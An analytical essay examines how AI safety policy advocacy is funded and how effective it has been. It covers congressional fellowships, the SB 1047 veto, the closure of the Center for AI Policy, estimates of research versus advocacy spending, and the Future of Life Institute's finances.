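The money that attracted the most attention in Washington went to a fellowship programme that did not call itself advocacy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, relayed Politico's finding that the three senators leading AI legislation for Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees helping to write AI rules.

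The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trained the fellows and helped them find posts. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not dispute the source of the money in an interview published the following month, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme because he had no charity of his own at first. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, while recent graduates had one of $70,000.

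The funding and the placements are well established, but what the fellows did with their positions is much less clear. Politico described them as part of a network that pushed Washington to focus on long-term risks, and critics feared this would distract Congress from rules that would constrain companies sooner. Lazzaro went further and presented the programme as Silicon Valley trying to sway officials from the inside, but she didn't identify a bill that a fellow had changed or an instruction from the funder.

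Critics accused the fellows of serving AI companies and of serving a donor who was unusually worried about AI. The ties to the companies were real, since Open Philanthropy had been an early funder of OpenAI and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. But the two accusations fit together poorly, because such a donor might want rules that the companies would hate. Critics who thought licences would protect the biggest companies from competition could believe both, but they needed evidence of what the fellows had advised.

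Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a simpler objection that doesn't depend on showing that anyone misbehaved. He called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon took no policy positions and left the work to the fellows and their hosts. He said it refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policy outcomes through the fellowship. As an example of the fellows' work, he cited one who had helped run the government's free Covid test programme. Horizon also said it didn't screen applicants for ideology. These rules would stop a donor from giving orders, but a donor could still choose to fund the programme because its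 applicants tend to share the donor's concerns, and that seems the more likely route for any influence.

Zwetsloot also said that Open Philanthropy was meant to be one funder among several. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles a donor list from tax returns, records about $30 million from 2022 to 2024, including a single grant of $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. That grant was more than four times the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. It is hard to judge how far Horizon depended on one funder because nearly 60% of the total came through organisations that manage donor-advised funds. Horizon's concentration index was about 0.16 if that money came from thousands of small donors, and about 0.96 if it all came from the people behind Good Ventures.

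A related dispute concerned RAND, a large research organisation that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. RAND helped the White House with President Biden's executive order on AI that October. A letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee cites Politico's report that RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts, but a RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. According to the letter, the order contains all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. This is better evidence of influence than anything published about the fellows. It shows that RAND influenced the order, though it doesn't establish whether Open Philanthropy had any influence on RAND's advice.

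### California's SB 1047

The new groups faced their biggest test in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state attorney general, and be able to shut the models down. The attorney general could have held developers liable for serious harm.

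In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it and help write it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three: the CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action was a progressive group with no particular interest in extinction. It wanted a public computing cluster so that academics could train models without venture capital, and someone combined its goals with those of the other sponsors in one bill, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that gave the supporters' side based on anonymous sources.

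The coalition grew well beyond the sponsors. Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and Anthropic came to support it after Wiener accepted some of its amendments. Opponents published a poll with a heavily slanted question, and supporters responded with a survey whose wording both sides had helped to write. That survey found Californians in favour of the bill by 62% to 25%. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

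The opposition included OpenAI, Google, Meta, several trade associations and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm also hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom's, to press for a veto, The American Prospect reported. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED. Many AI companies had spent a year lobbying Newsom and legislators alongside the California Chamber of Commerce, CBS News reported.

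No reliable total exists for what either side spent on SB 1047, because California's lobbying reports, like the federal ones, don't divide an organisation's spending between bills. In the summer of 2024, for example, Google reported paying $7 million to a trade association and $2.75 million to a taxpayers' group. LAist found that these groups ran advertisements against two other bills, which concerned payments from tech companies to news publishers, but Google's payments could easily be mistaken for spending against SB 1047.

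The $9.75 million still shows how much one company could spend in a single quarter on a state fight that mattered to it. It is about six times what SFF gave the CAIS Action Fund in its whole 2024 round, and some or all of the SFF money may have arrived after the veto.

### Did money decide the veto?

Newsom gave a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he said the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models. He argued that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten found this hard to believe, because opponents had complained that the bill might apply to small developers, supporters had promised that it wouldn't, and hardly anyone on either side was asking Newsom to regulate small models too. The blog is partisan,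 but it seems right about the lobbying. Still, we can't infer Newsom's private reason from the weakness of his public one.

Supporters of SB 1047 suspected that Ron Conway, a technology investor, had influenced Newsom's veto. Conway helped organise the industry against an attempt to remove Newsom from office in 2021 and gave $200,000 to the campaign against it. He apparently lobbied against the bill, which Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, two other wealthy investors, also opposed. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* attributed the veto to this kind of pressure, but it is an opinion piece, and the timing fits a long friendship between Conway and Newsom at least as well as the idea that Conway bought the veto.

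Spending alone is a poor explanation for the veto. Legislators faced much of the same lobbying and passed the bill by wide margins. Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, also supported the bill, but a Democratic governor owed him no favours. The opponents did have a relationship with the governor, who had the final decision unless two thirds of each house voted to override him. The Assembly vote had been five short of that.

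Newsom was also wary of technology bills in general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he and leading Democrats dropped the proposal to make Google and Meta pay news publishers, in favour of a $250 million deal that cost the companies far less. This wariness may help explain the veto, but it may itself be partly a response to how hard technology companies fight such bills, as Google did with its $9.75 million.

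Judging from the record, I think money mattered mainly through access that took years to build and that the sponsors could not have bought in 2024, even with a much larger budget.

Astral Codex Ten similarly said that the opponents had spent decades building political influence, while the AI safety side had barely existed that long.

The sponsors issued a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), promising to keep going. Supporters disagreed about how to proceed. Some wanted a broader alliance with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation, and a bill that included something for each group. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, warned that this would turn AI safety into a general anti-technology cause. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency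 rules.

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, included the last two of those but did not require audits. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Newsom had the same wealthy friends as the year before, so the bill's content evidently mattered, but the industry also opposed the narrower bill less strongly.

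## 2025: the closure of the Center for AI Policy and advocacy's share of safety funding

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) ran out of money about two years after its launch and had already closed when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It had lobbied Congress for much stricter rules than California's and never had more than ten staff. Its director and one of its researchers complained that donors funded too much research and too little advocacy, and each estimated the size of the imbalance. Their estimates are rough, but earlier totals for AI safety funding gave no figure for advocacy.

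### Two years of lobbying Congress

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the centre, a 501(c)(4), in June 2023. Its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, which Jaan Tallinn mainly funded, according to the launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. Thomas Larsen, the first chief executive, left in spring 2024, and Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined as legislative director, became executive director.

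The centre wanted laws that would make companies less likely to build or release extremely dangerous AI systems. Its model bill, first published in April 2024, would have required private audits of the most advanced systems and created a small federal office that could block a release if an audit looked inadequate. The bill also covered legal liability, the tracking of AI chips, and emergency powers against a system escaping human control. A year later the staff rewrote it to appeal to Republicans, giving more work to private auditors and less to regulators. The centre didn't ask for a pause in AI development, an idea that Green-Lowe says congressional staff met with blank stares before soon ending the meeting.

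Green-Lowe reports some modest successes. Congressional offices accepted the centre's edits to three draft bills, but none of the bills passed. He won't name the offices because that would breach Washington custom. The centre also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a 2024 proposal to spend $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. Green-Lowe thinks it absurd that nobody else endorsed such a cheap and uncontroversial bill. The lack of other endorsers suggests that very few groups were doing this kind of work.

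The centre also counted 406 meetings with congressional staff over 23 months, or about 53 a quarter, one for every ten members of Congress. Green-Lowe says the centre met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, so either there were few such staff or the pace had risen considerably by the end. The team averaged about six people and reached its full size only in January 2025. At the centre's final cost of $160,000 per employee a year, six people would have cost about $1.8 million over 23 months. That is $4,500 per meeting, though the total also covers all the centre's other work. The real figure was probably lower, because the first staff were volunteers.

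None of this shows how much influence the centre had. Tristan Williams, a research fellow there, wrote after the closure that the staff didn't really know. Green-Lowe expected Congress to pass strong rules only after a mass movement formed or an AI disaster shocked the country, and he wanted to have a finished bill and trusted contacts ready by then. A donor who accepted this plan had almost no way to tell after two years whether it was working.

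### The failed appeal

In 2024 the centre had little trouble raising money. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that he needed 80 hours to find each new employee and one hour to raise the money for that person's annual salary, so he hired as fast as he could find suitable people. In 2025 funding fell by more than half.

He published an appeal that May. The centre needed at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. It had about $150,000 in reserve, enough for five weeks. Open Philanthropy had turned it down, as had Longview Philanthropy (which advises wealthy donors), the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, the funding platform Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and the fund manager JueYan Zhang.

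Green-Lowe still hoped for money from five sources, but most of it would have come too late:

- FLI would announce its grants in June.
- SFF, which had supported the centre before, was limiting its grants to 501(c)(4)s and probably wouldn't pay until September or October.
- The Siegel Foundation hadn't yet agreed to consider an application.
- A private donor had pledged money to a sister charity that the centre was setting up, but the IRS hadn't approved it.
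- The centre was raising money from the public through Center for AI Policy projects on Manifund, one of them for work on chemical and biological risks.

Green-Lowe expected that even generous gifts from all five would barely cover the year. Staying open from June through September alone would have cost more than $500,000. The appeal failed, and the centre closed.

### Mistakes and unexplained refusals

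When Williams began writing about the closure, he believed funders were broadly against advocacy. He changed his mind after several people who knew the funders told him the centre's own failings had mattered more. It had hired too quickly, so some people were in jobs that didn't suit them and the team lacked technical expertise. A reorganisation only partly fixed this. The staff also disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. Williams wrote that he couldn't blame a funder for counting that against the centre.

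Green-Lowe puts more weight on Larsen's departure. He says Larsen lost interest mostly for private reasons, and that donors read far too much into it. Some donors eventually told him that other groups achieved more for the money, but couldn't or wouldn't say what they were comparing. He says he would probably have accepted their judgement if they had named people he had offended, or explained why his proposals were unrealistic.

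One large donor did describe a method to Green-Lowe, which was to estimate how much good a group's bills would do if they passed, and then ask how close they had come to passing. He objected that his bills were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good. However, a bill that has made little progress scores close to zero on the second part, which cancels almost any benefit on the first. The method therefore favours modest bills, especially early in a campaign. The donor had a reason to be strict, though, because anyone can claim enormous benefits for a bill that has no chance of passing.

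The complaint about donors and the list of mistakes may be connected. In 2024 donors gave large sums after very little scrutiny, which encouraged Green-Lowe to hire quickly. The hiring caused problems that donors may have held against the centre a year later.

Open Philanthropy evidently didn't object to all lobbying. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* quotes Williams as saying that Open Philanthropy had made large grants to both the charity and the lobbying arm of Americans for Responsible Innovation. That group put more effort into moderate bills, such as funding for the federal agency that writes voluntary AI standards. So the centre's strategy or staff may have deterred Open Philanthropy.

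Party politics is another possible explanation. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. The centre courted both parties, and nothing published shows that these limits affected it. A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal who worked in government relations suggested that press stories linking advocacy groups to their funders had made prominent donors nervous, but did not know whether this had influenced anyone.

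### Where the $20 million comes from

Williams estimated that direct advocacy, by which he meant roughly the lobbying that 501(c)(4)s do, received about $20 million a year. He got there in four steps:

1. He looked through the grants that funders publish and judged that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy. He didn't do a full calculation.
2. He allowed for unpublished grants and for individual donors, and said he was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%.
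3. He asked someone familiar with the field's funding, who guessed between 1% and 10%, with 2.5% as the most likely figure.
4. He put all spending on AI safety at between $400 million and $2 billion a year, with a best guess of $800 million, and took 2.5% of that.

The $20 million figure is therefore one person's best guess multiplied by another's. If the share is right and only the total is uncertain, the figure ranges from $10 million to $50 million. If both are uncertain, it ranges from $4 million (the lowest share of the lowest total) to $300 million (the highest share of the highest total).

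The first step is based on very few grants. Williams found one published Open Philanthropy grant for direct advocacy, several from SFF, and one from FLI to Encode. He found none from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Longview doesn't publish most of its grants.

His definition also leaves out a lot of advocacy. PauseAI US is a charity, so a gift that pays for its protests wouldn't count. FLI's own campaigns wouldn't count either, because the institute pays for them from its reserves rather than through a grant. If grassroots work and public campaigns are included, advocacy's share must be larger than 2.5%, but these figures aren't enough to calculate how much larger.

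The $800 million figure looks high if it is meant to cover donors' grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each major funder gave in 2025, and the amounts add up to about $566 million. That total includes $85 million from a Coefficient Giving fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

| Total for 2025 | Amount | 2.5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Williams's best guess | $800 million | $20 million |
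| Sum of the funders on Manifund's list | $566 million | $14 million |
| The same, without the general catastrophic risk fund | $481 million | $12 million |

Manifund's figures include some regranted money twice and omit grants that funders never published. Smaller donors, government programmes and the AI companies' own safety teams could easily account for the missing $234 million. But the 2.5% was an estimate of advocacy's share of donors' money. If the $800 million includes the salaries of safety researchers at Google DeepMind, applying 2.5% to it overstates advocacy's funding.

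As another check on the result, Green-Lowe counted just under 56 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the US. At the centre's cost of $160,000 per employee, they would cost about $9 million a year, whereas $20 million would be about $360,000 each. Outside lobbyists, polls and advertising could explain some of the difference, and the centre said it paid below the market rate. Spending on US AI safety lobbying in 2025 therefore seems more likely to have been between $10 million and $20 million than above $20 million.

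### Three researchers for every advocate

To count the advocates, Green-Lowe went through the public websites of organisations working on US AI governance and looked up some of their staff on LinkedIn. He counted people with titles like "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people who worked in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He classified managers and support staff by what their organisation mostly did. He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and anyone who appeared to want no coordination of AI companies.

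This gave him 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He was confident that the true ratio was between three and four. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his summary of his seven posts arguing for advocacy, he rounded the ratio down to three.

Several of his choices were debatable. He left out his own ten colleagues because they were about to lose their jobs, and the research group Epoch AI, with 22 staff, because it mostly forecasts AI progress. He also left out 64 researchers at three British organisations.

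| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Green-Lowe published it | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With his ten colleagues as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With the British researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| With a fifth of the researchers as advocates | 162 | 96.25 | 1.7 |

Williams thought a ratio of five to one was more realistic. The count comes close to that if it includes the British researchers, but then it should also include British advocates, such as ControlAI's staff.

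The weakest part of the method is its reliance on job titles, because a policy analyst who spends most of the week briefing congressional staff counts as a researcher. Williams wrote reports that the centre handed out at its congressional briefings, and he considers this advocacy. Green-Lowe partly allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as good at it as a professional, which lowered the ratio to about 2.8. If a fifth of the researchers actually worked as advocates, the ratio would fall to 1.7.

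He didn't publish his list, so outsiders can't check how he classified anyone. He explained that some groups present themselves as mainstream think tanks, and that others fear attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thought this secrecy was a mistake but didn't want a fight over it to distract from his argument, so he offered to show the list privately to people he trusted. He also said he compiled it from public pages in a few hours, so somebody else could do the same.

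### Next to technical research

The gap is much wider between advocacy and technical work. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, said it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. That is almost 18 times Williams's estimate of direct advocacy funding from all donors. The comparison may overstate the gap, because commitments can cover several years and field-building can include training people for policy jobs. Even if only half of the money was for technical research in 2025, that half would be nearly nine times the advocacy estimate.

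A single grant can be larger than Williams's entire estimate. Coefficient gave Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit, more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, about 100 times the Center for AI Policy's minimum annual budget.

Neither grant appears in Coefficient's public database. Both are very large and neither is for lobbying, so advocacy's share might be smaller in complete records than in the published ones. Williams had assumed that unpublished grants would raise advocacy's share, since funders have more reason to hide political gifts.

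It is unclear whether the share has changed since 2025. Funders on Manifund's list expected to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total, though some of that is for other causes. Direct advocacy would need about $46 million in 2026 to stay at 2.5%. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include liability laws and speed limits on AI development, and the fund's grants nearly doubled in 2026. However, Manifund doesn't separate advocacy grants from research grants, and the organisation that runs SFF's grant process said it didn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. An undated post, *Stop donating to AI safety research*, says that most big funders still avoided advocacy about extinction risk, with SFF among the few exceptions. Advocacy groups may have received more money in 2026 even if their funding grew more slowly than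 research funding.

### The case for putting research first

A failed research project mostly wastes money, but a failed campaign can do lasting harm by turning one party against AI safety or getting a bad law passed, and Congress rarely repeals its laws. Williams takes this risk seriously and suggests writing expiry dates into bills. He also points out that AI was becoming a political issue whether or not safety groups lobbied. That is a good reason to fund some advocates, but it doesn't address a donor's worries about a particular group. Donors can reasonably demand more evidence of good judgement from a lobbyist than from a mathematician, and this is part of what Williams objects to when he says their standards are too high.

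Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has a related worry about timing. If even California rejects a fairly modest safety bill, legislators elsewhere may conclude that the case for such bills is weak. Green-Lowe replies that companies would oppose a serious bill whenever it appeared, since four of them alone had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. He is probably right that waiting wouldn't prevent opposition, but it might improve the chances of passing a bill if public concern is growing or the next bill is better. SB 53 became law a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

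Donors also worry that a weak group will use up access that a better one needs. Williams doubts this, citing Representative Bill Foster, who came to the centre's demonstration of AI risks and later attended other groups' events. But Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so one half-hour meeting could use up all of that time. The worry is weaker for the few staff who handle AI policy full-time, and these were the people the centre mostly tried to meet.

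The shortage of good advocates is harder to dismiss. According to *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, funders preferred to back very senior people they already knew, perhaps with 20 years' experience, while people who worked in policy cared more about choosing the right projects and noted that senior figures bring political baggage. Williams counted more than ten programmes that train people for AI safety research and none that trains advocates.

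Green-Lowe thinks money would solve much of this. A recruitment firm would charge about 20% of a salary to find candidates, and experienced lobbyists with mortgages would be more willing to join a group with several years of funding. His experience partly supports this. When the centre offered lower salaries in 2024, the applicants had what he called "serious and obvious problems". But the centre made its hiring mistakes in a year when money was plentiful, so money alone evidently isn't enough.

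Finally, many proposals aren't ready for anyone to promote. Green-Lowe listed eleven ideas that researchers had published but nobody had developed into a workable bill or treaty. One was to require AI companies to carry insurance. Larsen had strongly supported this, but the centre never worked out how much insurance to require or which harms it should cover. Green-Lowe blames the backlog on a lack of advocates, but answering those questions takes research, though of a more practical kind than most AI governance papers. He would like 10% or 20% of people in AI governance to work on turning ideas into bills and treaties.

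Advocates also learn things that researchers would miss. Congressional offices kept asking the centre which department should run its proposed agency. The centre's staff asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards, and learned that it didn't want to enforce rules. They concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office, and Senator Mitt Romney later proposed the same arrangement.

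### The case for putting advocacy first

Green-Lowe's main argument is that one more advocate would help more than one more researcher. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive but five can't do much for a single builder. By his count, there were fewer than 60 advocates to use the work of about 200 researchers, and much of that work didn't recommend anything specific enough for a legislator to adopt.

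The comparison works only if research reaches governments through advocates. Sometimes researchers reach them directly, as RAND did when it advised the White House on President Biden's executive order. AI companies and standards bodies can use research too. The argument also fits poorly with the centre's own staffing. Green-Lowe said he couldn't cut any significant post because the centre's two lobbyists needed support from policy experts, organisers, a communications director and a fundraiser. He would count many of these people as advocates, but he clearly didn't think another lobbyist was always the best next hire.

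The argument from time is stronger. In May 2025 Green-Lowe estimated that even a bill with massive support would not produce working rules until about October 2027. Building a mass movement first would add about three years, delaying the rules until around 2030. He thinks Congress was ready to act in spring 2023, after the public warnings about AI, but safety groups had no bill to offer and nobody to lobby for one. Groups that don't hire until the next such moment will probably miss it too.

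Some donors also doubt that technical research will succeed in time. *Where I am donating in 2024* gives this as a reason to prefer advocacy for rules that would slow AI down. The post against donating to research adds that laws can force companies to use the safety methods that researchers invent. Both arguments are limited by the fact that a law can't usefully require a safety test that nobody knows how to perform. The centre's own bill depended on auditors who could tell whether an advanced system was dangerous, and they would need technical research to do so.

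Advocates need research, but they don't need it to receive 97.5% of the money. On Williams's figures, doubling direct advocacy would take $20 million from the $780 million that goes to everything else, a 2.6% cut that would barely affect research. The change would be justified if the next $20 million of advocacy did more good than the least useful $20 million of research, even if research does more good on average.

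In practice, donors can't move money so freely. Williams estimates that 38% of US giving comes through foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes, which often can't support a 501(c)(4). An extra $20 million might also do little good if it arrived all at once and groups hired in a hurry, as the Center for AI Policy did. A promise of three years' steady funding would probably have helped the Center more than a larger donation in 2024.

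## How large the organisations are: budgets, staff and reserves in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, almost 29 times the $1.6 million that the Center for AI Policy had needed to stay open for another year. More than half of FLI's spending was grants to other charities. Nearly all of its income that year came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin had given it in 2021, which reached it through a related foundation. The next largest advocacy group with known figures, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), spent about $7 million in 2024, partly on research.

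### The latest figures

| Group | Legal form | Year | Revenue | Spending | Reserves | Largest known donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 501(c)(3) | 2025 | $45.4 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million (net assets) | Lightcone Foundation, with Buterin's money |
| Center for AI Safety | 501(c)(3) | 2024 | $10.2 million | $7.2 million | At most $12.6 million (total assets) | Good Ventures, SFF, donor-advised funds |
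| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | 2024 | $5.2 million | At least $2.2 million (estimate) | At most $3.5 million (total assets) | Open Philanthropy Action Fund |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | 2023 | $0.7 million | Missing | Missing | SFF |

The years differ because some accounts come out later than others. The row for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) comes from its audited *Financial Statements*, which the auditors signed in June 2026 and which appear in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. The other rows come from US tax returns for 2023 or 2024.

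The CAIS figures come from copies of its 2024 return. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* and LucidoData's *Center for AI Safety Inc* give the same revenue. Impala calls the $7.2 million the operating budget, which presumably means spending.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spent an estimated total of at least $2.2 million in 2024, excluding its sister charity. ARI had no employees in 2023, its first year, and ended that year with a surplus of about $0.5 million, according to Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. It took in $5.2 million in 2024 and held assets of $3.5 million at the end of the year, according to LucidoData's *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*. Subtracting those assets from the surplus and income gives $2.2 million, and ARI spent more than that if it had debts.

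ARI may have grown a great deal since then. Impala puts the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's support for it at $16.8 million but gives no date. ARI's revenue for 2023 and 2024 combined was $5.7 million, so if Impala's figure is right and all the money went to the 501(c)(4), at least $11 million must have arrived later. Impala's figure comes from a machine-written summary and needs checking against ARI's return for 2025.

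The row for the CAIS Action Fund is the most out of date. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* gives its 2023 revenue as $718,870. The IRS received the 2023 return on 15 November 2024, almost seven weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill the fund had sponsored. SFF granted the fund $1.6 million in 2024, more than twice its 2023 revenue, so the fund is probably larger now.

The table omits nine groups: Encode, ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Secure AI Project, the AI Policy Network (which lobbies in Washington), the AI Policy Institute, The Midas Project (which monitors AI companies), PauseAI Global and PauseAI US. Most are probably much smaller than FLI. MIRI may be as large as CAIS, since it received $19.6 million in cryptocurrency gifts in 2021.

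It is at least known how badly some of these groups needed money after the Center for AI Policy closed. The AI Policy Network had enough for most of 2026. The Secure AI Project was still raising money for 2026 and 2027, and especially wanted individual donors, at any amount, to show that it had broad support. PauseAI US was also looking for money. Encode was in a better position, with a grant from SFF and a larger one from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *2024 Grants* describes the larger grant as general support, so Encode could decide how to use it.

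The table has no staff column because the only headcount, ARI's zero for 2023, is no longer useful. FLI's payroll was $5.0 million in 2025, which would pay for roughly 25 to 33 people at an average cost of $150,000 to $200,000 each.

### What happened to Buterin's gift

In 2020 FLI spent $469,000 and reported no salaries, according to the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. The next year it reported $670.5 million in contributions, nearly all of it Buterin's coins, valued when FLI received them.

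FLI lost about 41% of that value, or about $274 million. It reported losses on sales of assets of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022. Its net assets also fell by $61 million more in 2022 than its reported income and spending account for, probably because investments it still held had lost value.

The returns also suggest that the $500 million Buterin remembered was the cash FLI alone raised from his gift, rather than a total shared with CryptoRelief, which got the other half of his coins. FLI had net assets of $537 million at the end of 2021 and spent $379 million in 2022.

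The accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) show where the money went next. The 2022 figures come from the accounts FLI published a year later, and the 2023 and 2024 figures come from its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Contributions | Grants to charities | Own programmes | Management | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.02 | 372.7 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 11.6 |
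| 2023 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 26.7 | 17.6 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

About half of the money FLI granted in 2022 went to two related organisations, so the total overstates how much it gave to other people's work. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million for the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but the first is exactly the amount Lightcone reported receiving in 2022. Some of the other $185 million may also have gone to related bodies.

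The Lightcone Foundation is in effect FLI's endowment. According to its first tax return, which Siviq reproduces, it had no employees, and its four directors were Max Tegmark (FLI's president), Anthony Aguirre (FLI's executive director), Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who were also four of FLI's five directors. The foundation ended 2022 with $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities.

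Lightcone has since been paying the money back to FLI: $4.25 million in 2023, $21.05 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025. The same dollars can therefore appear in FLI's accounts as a contribution in 2021, a grant in 2022 and a contribution again a few years later. Anyone who adds up FLI's contributions since 2021 will count Buterin's gift more than once.

Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists other Lightcone grants, including $8.0 million to the Improve the News Foundation and $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation. It dates them to 2026, but the same list includes the payments that FLI received in 2023 and 2024, so the others were probably made in those years too.

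Another $20.75 million went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds. Lightcone used the first $10 million to set up such a fund in 2022. It told the IRS that it "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. The public can't see which groups received the money or how much is left.

No recent balance for Lightcone is available, but it can be roughly estimated. The $147.7 million, less $46.0 million of grants for 2023 and 2024 and the $45.2 million that went to FLI in 2025, leaves $56.5 million before investment returns, which could easily have been large. With growth of 10% a year, Lightcone would have had about $98 million at the end of 2025. With 20%, which is closer to how US shares performed over those years, it would have had about $149 million. These estimates assume that the 2023 and 2024 grants were split evenly between the two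 years, and that Lightcone gave nothing to anyone else in 2025.

Between $61 million and $154 million of the $670.5 million gift (9% to 23%) was probably still available to FLI at the end of 2025. This includes the $4.3 million in FLI's own accounts, but not whatever remains in the donor-advised fund, in the Future of Life Foundation, or from the $185 million whose recipients are unclear.

### Campaigns and grants

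FLI gave $26.7 million to other charities in 2025 and spent $17.6 million on its own programmes. Those programmes include other work besides campaigns, so FLI spent at most $17.6 million on its own campaigns. The minimum is perhaps the $5.8 million it spent on marketing and communications. Most of the rest of the $17.6 million went to programme staff ($4.5 million), legal and professional fees ($3.9 million), contracts and awards ($2.0 million), and travel and events ($1.3 million). FLI's grants were therefore between 1.5 and 4.6 times its spending on its own campaigns.

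The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) spending on public work roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. An earlier version of its *Finances* page listed media and outreach as 11% of the $17 million it spent in 2024, or about $1.9 million. The growth rate is approximate because the 2024 percentages were unaudited, and the audit later revised the share for grants from 49% to 42%.

Little of this counts as lobbying under US tax law. If FLI has opted for the dollar limit on lobbying by charities, it can spend at most $1 million a year, about 2% of its 2025 budget.

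The grants also pay for advocacy. Manifund counts eight grants on FLI's list for 2025, worth $7.08 million in total. The largest was $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which does research and promotes it to policymakers. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI got $1.95 million, and the media company HITRECORD got $1 million for online content about AI risk.

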